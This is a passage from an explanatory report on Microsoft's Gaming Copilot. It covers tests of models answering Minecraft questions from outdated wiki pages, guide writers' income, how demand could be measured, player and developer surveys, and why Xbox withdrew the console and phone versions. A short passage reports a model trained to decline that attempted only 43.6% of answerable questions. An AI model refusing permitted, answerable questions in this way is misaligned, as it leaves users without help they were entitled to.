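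The search found the pages on horse armour, but they listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond. One model, Gemma 4 31B, replied that the text did not contain the answer and that answering would require knowing whether copper horse armour existed. Another, Qwen3 32B, told the player that the armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. It also gave the figure for golden armour, 7, in case the player had meant that.

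Qwen had treated the item's absence from an old page as proof that it wasn't in the game. A player with the armour in their inventory knows it exists, but could easily believe the zero and throw it away. Without the wiki, a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave a made-up value of 8, which would make copper better than gold. When given the old pages, it answered that it didn't know.

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on 300 questions about things added to Minecraft after the wiki was copied. Without wiki passages, the models responded that they lacked the answer only 17.1% of the time on average. Providing five passages from the old wiki raised this rate to 56.4%. Allowing up to two more searches lowered it to 46.4% and barely changed the models' accuracy on questions the old wiki could answer.

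This is compatible with the results of Mao and colleagues. Their small model did much better when it could keep searching, but their library usually held the answer. When the answer is missing, extra searching can turn up more material that looks relevant and lead the model to answer anyway.

Newer and larger models were no better at declining to answer impossible questions, although Thakur and colleagues chose their models partly for cost, so the strongest ones may do better. One small model that its developers had trained to decline such questions did so 89.3% of the time, up from 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered. Microsoft would have faced the same trade-off between an assistant that makes up answers and one that too often declines to give them.

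Unlike the models in this test, Gaming Copilot could search the current web. That helps only once somebody has updated a page and the search ranks it above the old ones. A patch that changes an existing fact is more dangerous than one that adds an item. If a boss was weak to fire until last week and every guide still recommends fire, the model finds a complete answer with no sign that it is out of date. It can summarise the guides accurately and link to them, and the player can still die by following the advice. A product can reduce this risk by checking whether a guide is older than the latest patch. Liu and colleagues attached game versions to their coach's strategies for this reason, arguing that plausible advice from an outdated description is worse for a player than no advice.

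Answers can get worse as a game ages because players who stay with it ask harder questions, as well as because of patches. In October 2025, the month after Gaming Copilot's general release on PC began, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ChronoPlay*, followed three games over time and tested how well four search tools found the relevant passages for questions written in the style of real players' posts. In the zombie game Dying Light 2, the best tool's top three results contained 55% of the relevant passages in one period and 42% in the next. Over the same periods, questions about how the game works grew from 18% to 31% of the total, and He and colleagues thought these were harder to match with the right page. An assistant that does well with beginners can therefore still disappoint them later.

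### The people who write the guides

In 2025, a Microsoft representative told GeekWire that the assistant used "public sources of information using the Bing search index". Those sources include the wikis, articles and videos that players make for one another. PC Gamer had guessed this when the PC test began in August 2025, writing sarcastically, "I wonder where the AI is pulling all of that insight from".

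Many guide writers earn advertising money when people visit their pages. An assistant that reads a guide and gives the player the answer inside the game can take away those visits. Xbox advertised Gaming Copilot as "The guide you want, when you want it" and promised help without leaving the game. The assistant linked to web pages it used, but it was supposed to make visiting them unnecessary. A player who hears the answer through a headset during a fight is especially unlikely to click a link.

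This affects the quality of the help as well as fairness to writers. After each patch, somebody has to play the game, notice what changed and correct the guide. If writers lose the income that pays for this work, assistants will have more outdated pages to draw on. In his early 2026 article, Corden asked where the information would come from if AI put guide writers out of work. The question is reasonable, though Windows Central has a stake in the answer because it publishes guides itself.

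Xbox responded to this worry at the Game Developers Conference in March 2026. Sonali Yadav, the product manager who also announced the console version there, spent the last part of the talk on creators. According to Kotaku, she said Xbox was "exploring" ways to license the gaming content that Gaming Copilot used, and that AI should "amplify content creators, not replace them". She did not say how licensing would work or how much Xbox might pay. The idea was plausible, because Microsoft had opened a marketplace for licensing publishers' content a month earlier.

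A scheme for game guides would still have been hard to design. One answer might combine a commercial website, a YouTube video and a volunteer wiki, and Xbox would have had to decide how much each contributed. It would also have been harder to agree a contract with the hundreds of people who may have written a wiki page than with a website's owner. Kotaku doubted that a fair deal from Xbox would make much difference, because it considered Google, not Microsoft, the main threat to creators' income. That is a good reason not to blame Gaming Copilot for the whole problem, but Xbox may still have owed something for the guides it used.

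Microsoft also had a plan that would have helped players more directly. The representative told GeekWire that the company intended to work with game studios to get "the most accurate game knowledge". A studio knows what is in a patch before anyone else does, so its data could have prevented many outdated answers. But the plan would not have paid the people who write guides, and might have left them with even fewer readers.

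Nothing public appears to have come of the licensing idea. Xbox announced no terms or partners in the eight weeks between Yadav's talk and Asha Sharma's decision to wind down the phone version, and Sharma's post did not mention creators' licences.

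## Measuring whether players wanted it

Xbox appears to have released only one set of figures on what players did with Gaming Copilot. According to Kotaku, Xbox said at the Game Developers Conference in March 2026 that 30% of usage was help with a game, 25% was finding games to play and 19% was talking to the assistant for its own sake. Kotaku didn't report what made up the other 26%, though some of it was probably questions about achievements and subscriptions, which Xbox also advertised as uses for the assistant.

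The percentages describe what people did after opening the assistant, so they don't show how many people opened it. If one beta had 10,000 sessions and another had 10 million, Xbox's percentages would mean players asked for help with a game in 3,000 sessions of the first and 3 million of the second. A slide showing only the percentages would look the same for both, but a company might cancel the first and hire more staff for the second.

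Even the number of sessions would not show how many people used the assistant or how often they came back. The 10 million sessions in the hypothetical large beta could come from 10 million people who each tried it once, which suggests curiosity, or from 500,000 people who each used it 20 times, which suggests a habit. It is also unclear what Xbox meant by "usage". If it counted messages or minutes, one long chat would count for more than several quick questions about controls, and a small number of people could account for the 19% of usage that was casual talk.

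Some of that casual talk may have been people trying out something new. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's general Copilot from January to September 2025. Short, vague exchanges such as "Hi Copilot" were common early in the year but became much rarer. Xbox's figures came from early testing, so its share of casual talk might also have fallen over time.

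The people using the assistant may also have changed. In data from Bing Copilot, an earlier form of Microsoft's chatbot, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that overall trends in use reflected differences between people who joined at different times rather than individuals' habits. The early testers' percentages may therefore be a poor guide to what people did with Gaming Copilot after its general release.

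Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found that at weekends, conversations about games outnumbered those about programming. Some people evidently took gaming questions to a chatbot that was not made for players. But the study ranks topics without giving the number of users, so it has the same limitation as Xbox's figures.

### What would have measured demand

Five other measurements would have told outsiders much more, although each can mislead if taken alone.

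| Measurement | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible players who try the assistant | Whether the idea interests people | Opening it by accident counts as trying it |
| Share of those players who return after a month | Whether the first try was worth repeating | Someone who rarely gets stuck has little reason to return |
| Share of problems solved | Whether the answers get players past obstacles | Many players would have succeeded anyway |
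| Share who switch it off | Whether people dislike having it there | Few people switch off something that is hard to remove |
| Effect on play time | Whether help keeps people playing | A good hint can also shorten a game |

Microsoft does not seem to have published any of these for Gaming Copilot.

How much a user count shows about demand depends heavily on who was eligible. According to Microsoft's *Gaming Copilot (Beta) available on Game Bar for Windows PC* (2025), the August 2025 test was only for Xbox Insiders enrolled in its PC Gaming Preview. A hundred thousand users in that group would have been much stronger evidence of interest than the same number among everyone who could use the assistant after its general release. Microsoft couldn't treat installations as evidence of interest, because the PC version installed automatically. Counts of how often people opened it would also have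 included accidental presses on the ROG Xbox Ally.

Xbox could have used its achievement records to measure whether the assistant helped players who were stuck. It could have compared players who asked for help beating a boss to similar players who were stuck on the same boss and had no assistant. If both groups beat the boss equally quickly, the advice probably made little difference, however much players liked it.

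Play time is relevant because Haiyan Zhang, the general manager of gaming AI, told the March audience that Xbox wanted AI to "deepen engagement and keep players coming back", according to Kotaku. Comparing play time before and after the launch would have been a poor test of the assistant, because play time was changing for other reasons and could have fallen even if the assistant helped people. Carless's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* quotes a July 2026 memo in which Asha Sharma wrote that Xbox's "player base and playtime have declined" since the start of the current console generation.

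Comparing users with non-users would err in the other direction, since the people who play most have the most chances to use an assistant. Xbox could have avoided both problems by offering the assistant to a random half of players and comparing the two halves. It also needed to measure more than hours played, because it originally promoted the assistant as a way to save time. Whether a stuck player was still playing the same game a week later would have been a better sign that the help worked.

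Microsoft does publish user numbers for some of its other AI products. In October 2025, it told investors that its Copilots for work, coding, security, science, health and consumers had more than 150 million monthly users combined. Three months later, it said that customers had bought 15 million seats of its workplace Copilot and that its office software had 450 million commercial subscribers. Foley (2026) calculated that the seats amounted to 3.33% of subscribers. Investors could judge the sales because Microsoft had also given the number of potential buyers.

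According to Foley, that was the first time Microsoft had released the number, so the lack of a figure for a gaming beta doesn't prove that few people used it. A company would usually mention a hit, though, especially while announcing a console version. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Xbox AI assistant Gaming Copilot is coming to consoles this year* (2026) said that the tool had not attracted much attention. Use was probably low, but this is a guess from fairly weak evidence.

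### Demand for a version nobody could try

Xbox never released the console version, so it couldn't take any of these measurements from ordinary use. It had to infer demand from other devices, tests or surveys.

Most console players could use only the phone version, which meant putting down the controller to ask for help. If few did so, they might have disliked the assistant or just found using the phone awkward. A console version could have let them keep hold of the controller, but typing with one is slow. Windows Central expected most console players to use their voices, which suits someone alone with a headset better than someone sharing a living room.

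The ROG Xbox Ally was in some ways a closer match, because it has built-in controls and its assistant can see the game. But people who buy a handheld Windows gaming PC are probably keener on new technology than most console owners, and playing on a small screen in your hands is different from playing on a screen across the room.

A limited console test would have given Xbox more direct evidence, but testing with volunteers creates selection bias, which means that the sample differs in a relevant way from the people it is supposed to represent. In a hypothetical case, 2% of console owners join a beta and 60% of them use the assistant every week, but only 5% of other owners would. Weekly use would then be 60% in the beta but only about 6% among all owners after a full release.

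Volunteers can also make a product look less popular than it is. People who enjoy testing unfinished features may try each one once and then stop using it, which would lower the share who return after a month. Xbox could have reduced both errors by inviting a random sample of console owners and counting everyone who ignored the invitation as a non-user.

Microsoft did ask Xbox users about this kind of assistant. Outlook Respawn's *Microsoft Surveys Users on AI Features for Xbox Game Pass* (2025) reports on a questionnaire that a Reddit user brought to light in December 2025. It proposed five features for the subscription:

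- tips or walkthroughs during a game
- an analysis of the player's performance afterwards
- a voice assistant
- personalised recommendations
- information about achievements and the player's account

Gaming Copilot already did most of these things, so the survey answers could be the best available evidence on console demand, particularly if Microsoft recorded which devices people owned. Microsoft does not seem to have published the answers. When Sharma later said that console players "aren't excited" about the assistant, she cited no data, so outsiders can't tell whether she was relying on this survey.

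### What players told the surveys

Four other published surveys cover players' attitudes to AI in games. GamesRadar+'s *Microsoft shares study of gamers* examined one that Microsoft commissioned from the research firm Edelman Data & Intelligence. Quantic Foundry (2025), a company that studies what motivates players, ran another. The consultancy Boston Consulting Group published the third in its *Video Gaming Report 2026* (2025). Carless, who runs a firm that analyses how people find games, surveyed users of the PC game store Steam.

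| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman, in GamesRadar+ | 1,500 US adult players, June to July 2025 | AI features they would find helpful in gaming | 79% chose at least one |
| Quantic Foundry | 1,799 players who had taken its online quiz, October to December 2025 | Use of generative AI in video games | 85% negative, including 63% who chose the most negative option |
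| BCG | About 3,000 players, 2025 | AI that makes art, stories or characters | Among adults, 10%, 7% and 5% negative respectively |
| Carless | About 3,800 committed Steam players, June to July 2026 | Buying games that disclose the use of AI | 43% had no big issue, 26% were neutral, 31% negative |

Only the Edelman survey directly covered AI help for players. The others mainly covered AI that makes parts of a game, such as its pictures or dialogue, which raises different objections. Someone can refuse to buy a game with AI artwork because they want studios to pay artists, but still be happy to ask a chatbot where to find a key.

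Quantic Foundry's respondents made a similar distinction, disliking AI most when it was used for artwork, music and writing. They were more open to AI that adjusts a game's difficulty to suit the player, with 26% positive and 24% neutral, but half were still against it. Difficulty adjustment is closer to what Gaming Copilot did, though it works in the background without a conversation. The firm suggested that players might also accept a tutorial tailored to the games they already know, but it had not asked them about one.

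Microsoft's 79% figure, which came from an Edelman survey, is weaker evidence of support for an assistant than it looks. A Microsoft spokesperson told GamesRadar+ that it was the share of respondents who selected at least one AI feature they would find helpful. Someone who wanted one feature and hated all the others therefore counted as "open to help from AI", and adding features to the list could only raise the total. It is also easier to agree that a feature sounds helpful than to let an assistant see your screen and wait for its answer. The survey included casual players who mostly used phones or tablets, and many of them may have had no use for an Xbox feature.

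A sample of 1,500 people is large enough for this purpose, though GamesRadar+ was more concerned about its size. If Edelman had picked them at random from all US adult players, the result would usually be within about two percentage points of the true figure. A larger survey with the same question would have been just as hard to interpret.

Quantic Foundry and BCG reported very different results. Quantic Foundry found that 77% of players were negative about AI-generated quests and 83% about AI-generated dialogue. BCG's figures for similar uses were 7% and 5%. The two firms also disagree about age. In Quantic Foundry's survey, only 3% of players aged 13 to 17 were positive about generative AI, compared with 22% of those aged 45 and over. BCG reported that children and young adults tended to be much more receptive than older players.

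The differences are too large to be due to chance. Quantic Foundry's respondents had sought out a quiz about their gaming motivations and then agreed to answer extra questions, so they were probably more devoted to games than most players. BCG pointed out that its respondents were judging features they had not experienced, and warned that many poor AI-made games could quickly change their minds. Xbox could not safely apply either survey's percentages to its console owners.

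The trend in Quantic Foundry's surveys may be more useful than the totals. In 2024, 46% of respondents were negative about AI-generated quests and dialogue, then a single survey item. If the two samples are similar, opinion had worsened sharply by the end of 2025, while Gaming Copilot was in testing. Xbox may have been launching an AI assistant at a bad time, even if players objected mainly to AI art and writing.

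Carless also asked people to describe in their own words which uses of AI they would accept. About 51% of the 2,100 usable answers accepted some uses and rejected others, according to an analysis done partly with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. People most often called help with programming acceptable. The respondents were unusually committed players whom Carless's firm had reached through giveaways, but their answers are a good reason to distrust any single figure for how players feel about "AI in games".

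### Why online reactions pointed both ways

Two days after Xbox promised the console version, Kotaku shared a clip of the assistant helping someone play Sea of Thieves. Kotaku later wrote in *Microsoft Kills the Copilot AI for Xbox Nobody Wanted* (2026) that many gamers, including Xbox fans, were "immediately repulsed". The words "Nobody Wanted" in the headline extend that reaction to all players.

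After the cancellation, Windows Central's *AI definitely has a place in gaming* (2026) asked the site's readers about AI in games and got mostly positive answers. One popular idea was a recap for people returning to a game after months away. A reader thought AI was most useful for "quality of life" improvements, but opposed software that aims or tracks enemies for the player.

Selection bias could explain both results. Someone who hates a clip is more likely to reply to it than someone who finds it mildly interesting, and people who join a forum about Microsoft products may like those products more than most players do. Collecting thousands more replies in either place would not have fixed this bias, because the same kinds of people would still have replied. The two groups were also responding to different things, since one had heard a particular assistant speak and the other could discuss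 any use of AI.

These reactions still help show what people object to or want. Xbox could not have learned from the forum how many of its customers would use the recaps suggested there, but it could have built a simple version using players' histories and tested it on a random group.

### Developers were judging something else

People who make games are often more hostile to generative AI than the players in the milder surveys. GDC (2026) surveyed more than 2,300 industry professionals for its annual report and found that 52% thought the technology was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier and 18% the year before that. Only 7% thought the effect was positive. But 36% used generative AI in their jobs, mostly for research, brainstorming and everyday tasks such as emails. Only 5% said they used it for features that players see, according to *AI is Theft, I Have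 to Use It, Otherwise I’ll Get Fired* (Carcasole, 2026).

Communications Workers of America's *Survey of Microsoft XBOX Video Game Workers on AI* (2026) reports the views of Microsoft's own developers. Between March and June 2026, the union surveyed 209 people at Xbox studios, most of them its members, and 155 at other companies. Over 70% were extremely concerned about AI stealing intellectual property and about its effect on the environment. Of those who used generative AI at work, 59% said it created extra work correcting mistakes. The union was negotiating with Microsoft over AI at the time, so it had an interest in publicising these worries.

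Developers also disagree among themselves. Sikorski, Matulewski and Czerwonka (2026), in *Adoption Attitudes toward Generative AI in the Game Development Industry*, studied 175 professionals and students and found that professionals with little experience had the most negative attitudes. Attitudes became positive after about five years in the industry. People early in their careers may have more reason to fear that AI will do the work they hope to learn.

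All three surveys were about how people make games and what AI might do to their jobs, so they can't show whether a player stuck on a boss would like to ask for help. Developers' opinions still mattered to Xbox because Gaming Copilot worked across the whole platform. Kotaku reported that it would be available in a studio's games even if the studio did nothing to support it. Xbox needs those studios to keep making games for its consoles, and it had hoped they would supply the assistant with accurate information.

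Some developers' reluctance may come from a guess that players would object to AI. BCG's *Gaming Industry Emerges from Post-Pandemic Slump* (2025) reports that half of developers had this worry. Xbox had good reason to take it seriously when dealing with studios, but it would have been a mistake to count it as separate evidence of what players wanted.

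## Why Xbox withdrew it, and whether the reasons hold

Microsoft put Asha Sharma in charge of its gaming business on 20 February 2026, and many players expected her to add AI to Xbox. She had spent two years as president of the CoreAI product division, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft ends Copilot AI on Xbox*, and had no experience in video games. Parreno later wrote that this was why her decision to drop Gaming Copilot surprised everyone.

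Sharma began by reassuring players. She promised not to flood Xbox with "soulless AI slop" and made three commitments to staff, which Thurrott's *Microsoft’s New Gaming CEO Elaborates on the ‘Return to Xbox’* lists as great games, the return of Xbox and the "future of play". In her first interview, with Windows Central, she said the return would start with the console, and that she had to protect the money and time players had already put into Xbox. She also said that "the plan's the plan until it's not the plan", which left her room to drop what she had inherited.

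The console version of Gaming Copilot was one of the plans Sharma inherited. Sonali Yadav promised it publicly on 12 March, 20 days after Sharma's appointment as chief executive, so Yadav's team had probably prepared the announcement before Sharma reviewed it. In April, Sharma told staff that Xbox would "re-evaluate our approach to exclusivity, windowing, and AI", according to Video Games Chronicle. (Windowing means releasing a game on some platforms earlier than on others.) She dropped the assistant no more than about five weeks later.

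### The state of the business

Xbox was in financial trouble by then. Microsoft reported that gaming revenue fell by $380 million, or 7%, in the quarter to March 2026. Revenue from content and services fell by 5%, and hardware revenue fell much more steeply because Xbox sold fewer consoles. For the previous quarter, Microsoft had reported falls of 9% in gaming revenue and 32% in hardware revenue. Wccftech's *Microsoft’s FY26 Q3 Earnings Show Second-Straight 30%+ Decline for Xbox Hardware* quotes a statement on the March-quarter results in which Xbox admitted that growth in players and revenue "has not yet met our ambition".

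Xbox's profit margins were also thin. In June, Sharma and Matt Booty, who ran the game studios, emailed all staff that "this cannot continue". Techdirt's article on the email puts the division's profit margin at 3%. Fortune (2026) reports that Sharma told employees in July Xbox's operating margins were three to ten times lower than those of comparable businesses. She blamed rising component costs, too many studios, too little money for the most popular series, and reliance on outside suppliers for engineering.

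Microsoft had already begun trying to regain players' goodwill. In a call with investors on 29 April, six days before Sharma's post, Satya Nadella described work to "win back fans" of Windows, Xbox, Bing and Edge (Microsoft, 2026). He talked at length about the versions of Copilot for office work, coding and security, but his prepared remarks did not mention the one for games. Xbox had changed its Game Pass prices the week before, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected the change to contribute to a fall of more than 10% in content and services revenue in the next quarter. Xbox was therefore already accepting lower income to please players when it withdrew the assistant, from which Microsoft had reported no income.

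### The memo, the new executives and a deleted post

Sharma's memo to staff on 5 May was about how Xbox worked. She complained that it was "too hard to ship impact quickly", that people spent too much time looking inward and not enough with the community, and that Xbox lacked depth in some of the fundamentals. Thurrott's *Xbox CEO Announces Leadership Changes, Kills Copilot on Console Plans* quotes the passage, which CNBC had seen first. The passage doesn't mention Copilot, but in her post on X, Sharma presented the withdrawal as part of the same shift.

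She filled some of the gaps with people she knew. The four executives she brought from CoreAI took these jobs:

| Executive | Earlier work | Job at Xbox |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Palmer | Vice president of product at CoreAI | Vice president of engineering and technical adviser to Sharma |
| Tim Allen | Head of design at CoreAI and at GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code | Head of design |
| Jonathan McKay | Head of growth at CoreAI | Head of growth |
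| Evan Chaki | General manager at CoreAI | Leader of a new team to simplify development and end repetitive work |

Quartz (2026) adds that Palmer's work would cover product strategy, developer tools and infrastructure. Two senior executives, Kevin Gammill and Roanne Sones, were leaving, although Sones would stay on as an adviser. Thurrott does not connect either departure to Gaming Copilot.

The same day, Jacob Andreou, who had run Copilot across Microsoft since March, reposted Sharma's announcement on X. He wrote that it was critical to "remove Copilot from places where it doesn't live up to its promise" and thanked Sharma for her "partnership on this", but deleted the post soon afterwards. Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026) shows the post and takes its deletion as a sign that Microsoft was still sensitive about admitting defeat.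 An article by The Information, reposted on the website Personal Learnings, also quotes the post and notes that it was gone.

Neither article gives Andreou's reason for deleting his post. He may have been embarrassed, or he may have noticed that, as head of Copilot, he seemed to be criticising his own product. The post is still important evidence because Sharma never said publicly that the assistant performed badly. Andreou came close to saying so, though "doesn't live up to its promise" could refer to wrong answers, low use or both.

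Gaming Copilot might not have lasted long even if Sharma had wanted to keep it. The Next Web's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* reports that Andreou merged Microsoft's consumer and business Copilot teams and cut redundant versions of the product. He later told the 11,000 people working on Copilot that it had to "earn the right to exist", according to CXM's *Copilot Now Has to Earn Its Keep, Microsoft Tells Staff* (2026). The gaming version, which had no published user numbers, would have struggled to do that.

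### What Sharma told Bloomberg

Sharma explained the decision in a live interview at the Bloomberg Tech conference in San Francisco. *My mandate is not 30% accountability margins* (Hoglund, 2026) dates the event to 4 June. The interviewer asked how Nadella had taken the decision, a natural question since he had previously called Microsoft a Copilot company, as Kotaku pointed out.

In the fullest text of her answer, published by Video Games Chronicle, she said her job was to decide where Xbox invests and what it prioritises, and that "our console players aren't excited about that experience in their console". She said she believed in AI but Xbox had to make sure it was "solving a problem" before releasing it, "and so I made that call".

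Reports differ on what Sharma said about Nadella. Parreno quotes her as saying "So Satya was cool with that". In Video Games Chronicle's version, the interviewer asked whether Nadella was okay with the decision, and she replied that it was "an Xbox decision" and that he had given her latitude. The second version is more likely, because her reply makes sense as an answer to that question. In that version, she never said whether he agreed. Pure Xbox's *Asha Sharma On Ditching CoPilot For Xbox* (2026) suggests she was hinting that he was not a big fan of the decision, but her words only establish who made it.

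Andreou thanked Sharma for her "partnership," which suggests that the Copilot group was also involved. That is compatible with Sharma's account, since she could have made the decision and then worked out the details with the people who supplied the chatbot.

She gave one clear reason, that console players were not interested, and hinted at another, that Xbox had better things to invest in. Commentators suggested that damage to the brand was a reason, and the cost of running an AI service may have been another. Each explanation depends on assumptions that Microsoft has not publicly shown to be true.

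| Explanation | Who offered it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Players did not want it | Sharma, about console players | Xbox knew what console players wanted, and people using the phone version felt the same |
| It took effort from more urgent work | Sharma in general terms, Pure Xbox more directly | The assistant needed a lot of work, and the same people or money could do more good elsewhere |
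| It harmed trust in Xbox | Commentators | Players held Copilot against Xbox, and removing it would improve their opinion |
| It cost too much to run | No Microsoft executive | Answers were expensive, or Xbox expected to give a great many of them |

A good explanation should also fit Sharma's silence about the PC version.

### Players did not want it

The direct evidence for this explanation is Sharma's statement. It is somewhat credible because she had access to usage data and probably to the answers from Microsoft's own survey. The explanation also fits the signs that few people used the assistant. But she cited no numbers, and the public surveys mostly asked about other kinds of AI.

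The best objection is that excitement is a poor test for this sort of product. Hardly anyone is excited about a search box, but people still find it useful. Most console players had never tried an assistant that could see their game, and someone uninterested in a chatbot on the television might still be glad of it after losing to the same boss for the tenth time.

Sharma's other test, whether the assistant solved a problem, is better. Getting stuck is a problem, and according to Xbox's own figures, help with a game was the most common use of the assistant. But the errors reviewers found in basic controls suggest that Gaming Copilot often didn't solve it better than a guide or a video. This is a stronger case for the withdrawal than the one Sharma made, because it doesn't depend on guessing how millions of console owners felt about something they had not used.

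It also covers the phone version, which Sharma's answer did not. She spoke only about console players and "their console", though some phone users were PC players. She gave no specific reason for withdrawing the phone version, although Xbox had months of data on its use. If people had stopped using it after a week, that would have been a good reason to remove it, and an easy one to state.

The PC version fits this explanation only if PC players were more interested in the assistant than phone and console players, or if Xbox had not yet decided what to do with that version. The assistant was more convenient on a PC and might have been more popular there, but Microsoft has not published figures that would show whether it was.

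### Xbox had more urgent work

Sharma came close to giving this reason when she told Bloomberg that her job was to decide "where we invest, what we prioritize". Pure Xbox was more direct, guessing that the assistant would have needed "significant investment" that Xbox could now put into features that mattered more to console owners.

The reasons are fairly convincing for the console version. Xbox would have had to build controls that worked from a sofa, test them on two consoles of different power, explain to players what the assistant recorded in a shared living room, and support the product for years after launch. A chief executive who thinks her division releases things too slowly has good reason to cancel an optional feature before taking on that work.

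Xbox had plenty of other work to do. By July, Sharma was saying that it had underfunded its popular series and needed a more self-reliant engineering culture. Those problems affected far more players than the lack of a chatbot did.

But Sharma never said how many people worked on Gaming Copilot or where they went. An engineer who has spent a year improving a chatbot's answers cannot immediately fix a console's online store. If the team was small, or if Andreou's group did most of the work, Xbox gained little by stopping.

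The cancellation also cannot explain most of Xbox's faster pace by June, if Sharma's count is right. Palumbo reports in *Xbox CEO Outlines Exclusivity Conundrum* that Sharma said in the Bloomberg interview that Xbox had shipped more in the last 100 days than in the previous year. About 70% of the time between her appointment and the interview had passed before she announced the withdrawal.

The argument is weaker for phones, because Xbox had already built that version and removing a released feature takes some work. But even a simple feature needs somebody to fix faults, answer complaints and update it when the underlying chatbot changes. Whether that was worth doing depends on how many people used it, and those numbers are missing.

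### It harmed trust in Xbox

By 2026, the Copilot name had become a liability with some of Microsoft's customers. Windows Latest reports that people blamed AI for a year of faults in Windows 11 and began calling the company "Microslop", which Microsoft banned from its official Discord server. The site argues that the brand had become "entirely toxic" to consumers. Gaming Copilot shared the name and had been the subject of a dispute over screenshots.

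Several writers saw the withdrawal as an attempt to win players back. Stevivor made this point in its headline, *Xbox wants to win you back by removing the Copilot AI*. Gameranx called the decision "transparently more for their PR than anything else", because people could still use the assistant on Windows, but thought it was a good way to show that Xbox was listening. ScreenHub's *Xbox ends development of AI Copilot for console* suggested that players' hostility to AI and complaints about the assistant's use of other people's guides may have influenced Sharma.

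Wanting good publicity is a legitimate reason to remove a feature. In her post, Sharma listed getting closer to the community as one of Xbox's main needs, and dropping Copilot was a cheap way to show she meant it. The Game Pass price cut probably pleased more people, but Microsoft expected it to reduce revenue.

The problem with this explanation is that the screenshot dispute was about the PC version, which Sharma's post did not address. If trust had been her main concern, she would have started with that version or at least mentioned it. Game Bar comes with Windows, so she may have needed the Windows group's agreement to remove the assistant, but she could still have mentioned it.

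Nobody has shown that Gaming Copilot drove any customers away from Xbox. Nadella told investors that Xbox set a record for monthly users in the first quarter of 2026, the quarter in which Yadav announced the console version. That figure covers people on many devices and is weak evidence of how they felt. Console sales were falling, but they had already dropped by about a third in the quarter before her announcement. The assistant may have annoyed the most devoted fans, who talk about Xbox the most, without affecting what most customers bought.

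If the name was the main problem, Xbox could have changed it, as Microsoft did with an AI feature in one of its Windows apps. Xbox's decision to withdraw the product instead suggests that Sharma saw something wrong with the assistant itself, or at least didn't think it was worth saving.

### It cost too much to run

Unlike a conventional game guide, which costs almost nothing extra per reader, an AI assistant uses computing power for every answer, and probably more if it has to interpret a screenshot or hold a spoken conversation. Microsoft was also short of computing power. Hood told investors that demand for its cloud services exceeded supply, and that she expected the shortage to last at least through 2026. Microsoft could not rent chips to cloud customers while using them to answer players' questions.

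An example with invented numbers shows when the cost of running the assistant would have mattered. Suppose each answer costs one cent and each user asks 20 questions a month. The assistant would cost $2.4 million a year with a million users and $120 million with 50 million users. *The non-gamer CEO racing to save Microsoft's Xbox* (Herrera, 2026) describes Xbox as a $21 billion business, and a 3% margin on that would be $630 million. The assistant would use up about 0.4% of that profit with a million users and 19% with 50 million.

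The cost explanation fits poorly with the claim that nobody wanted the assistant, because if few people used it, it was cheap to run. Cost becomes a serious reason only if Xbox feared that the console version would be popular but bring in no money. That is possible, but Xbox could have limited free questions or reserved the assistant for Game Pass members. Microsoft had asked players about AI features for the subscription.

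The PC version also doesn't fit the explanation that Xbox withdrew Copilot to save computing power. It could take screenshots and hold long voice conversations, so each user probably needed more computing power than someone typing questions into a phone. A company trying to save computing power would have withdrawn that version first. Microsoft was also getting better at running these models. Nadella said software and hardware improvements had enabled its most-used Copilot models to do 40% more work.

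Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft expected Xbox's studios to reach profit margins of 30%. When the interviewer asked Sharma about this, she played down the pressure to save money and said her mandate was to make Xbox "the number one". A chief executive in her position would probably say that whether or not it was true, and a month later she was cutting jobs. But nothing public ties Gaming Copilot's running costs to its withdrawal, and saving money is the weakest of the four explanations.

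The evidence therefore supports different reasons for withdrawing the console and phone versions. The best explanation for the console version is that Xbox saw too little demand to justify much more work. This could be true even if players didn't hate the assistant and it wasn't expensive. The most likely reason for the phone version is that few people used it and it did little that a search engine couldn't. Sharma has confirmed only part of the first explanation and none of the second.

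### Dropping a chatbot while hiring AI executives

Sharma's new executives made some people doubt that Xbox was turning away from AI. PC Gamer suggested that readers who disliked AI might want to look away from the appointments. The games site Aftermath was glad to see Copilot go, but thought it "highly unlikely" that the newcomers would make good decisions. Destructoid pointed out that most of the new leaders had a background in AI, including McKay, the former head of growth for ChatGPT.

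The sceptical reading is that removing an unpopular chatbot earned Xbox some goodwill, which made it easier to keep using AI in making games, where players would be less likely to notice it.

But someone who has built tools for programmers can run an engineering department and help Xbox release updates faster without adding any AI feature to a console. Sharma complained about slow delivery in the memo announcing the appointments. She had also worked with these people before, and new chief executives often bring colleagues they trust.

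The job descriptions mostly support the reply. Palmer took over engineering, Allen took over design, and Chaki was to make development simpler. McKay's appointment is less obviously about engineering, since getting people to use ChatGPT is very close to what Gaming Copilot needed. But Xbox also needed more players and subscribers. Sharma is unlikely to have cancelled a chatbot on the day she announced McKay's appointment if she had planned to push one on them.

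So Sharma was not inconsistent, but the sceptics were right that Xbox was not giving up AI. She told Bloomberg, as Palumbo reports, that she was "blown away" by how Xbox's studios used AI for prototypes and repeated drafts, although she thought the work was not yet ready for finished games. She estimated that 30% of game development is software work, where other businesses' AI tools would also apply. She did not expect AI to replace big-budget games, but thought it might create a new category of game and let more people make them.

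Five days later, at a Fortune conference, she described her strategy as grounding Xbox in its gaming roots instead of AI (Herrera, 2026, *‘Not an Allbirds Moment’*). The two statements are compatible if she meant that games come first and AI is a tool for making them, but a player who read only the second could easily be misled.

The withdrawal also did little to help the developers who had told the Communications Workers of America that they worried about AI, since some of their concerns could grow as studios use more AI. A team created to end "repetitive work" may help a programmer who spends hours waiting for tests but may also alarm a junior employee whose job is mostly such work. Xbox cut thousands of jobs later in the year, but Sharma's stated reasons were mostly costs and too many studios, so there is no good basis for blaming those cuts on AI.

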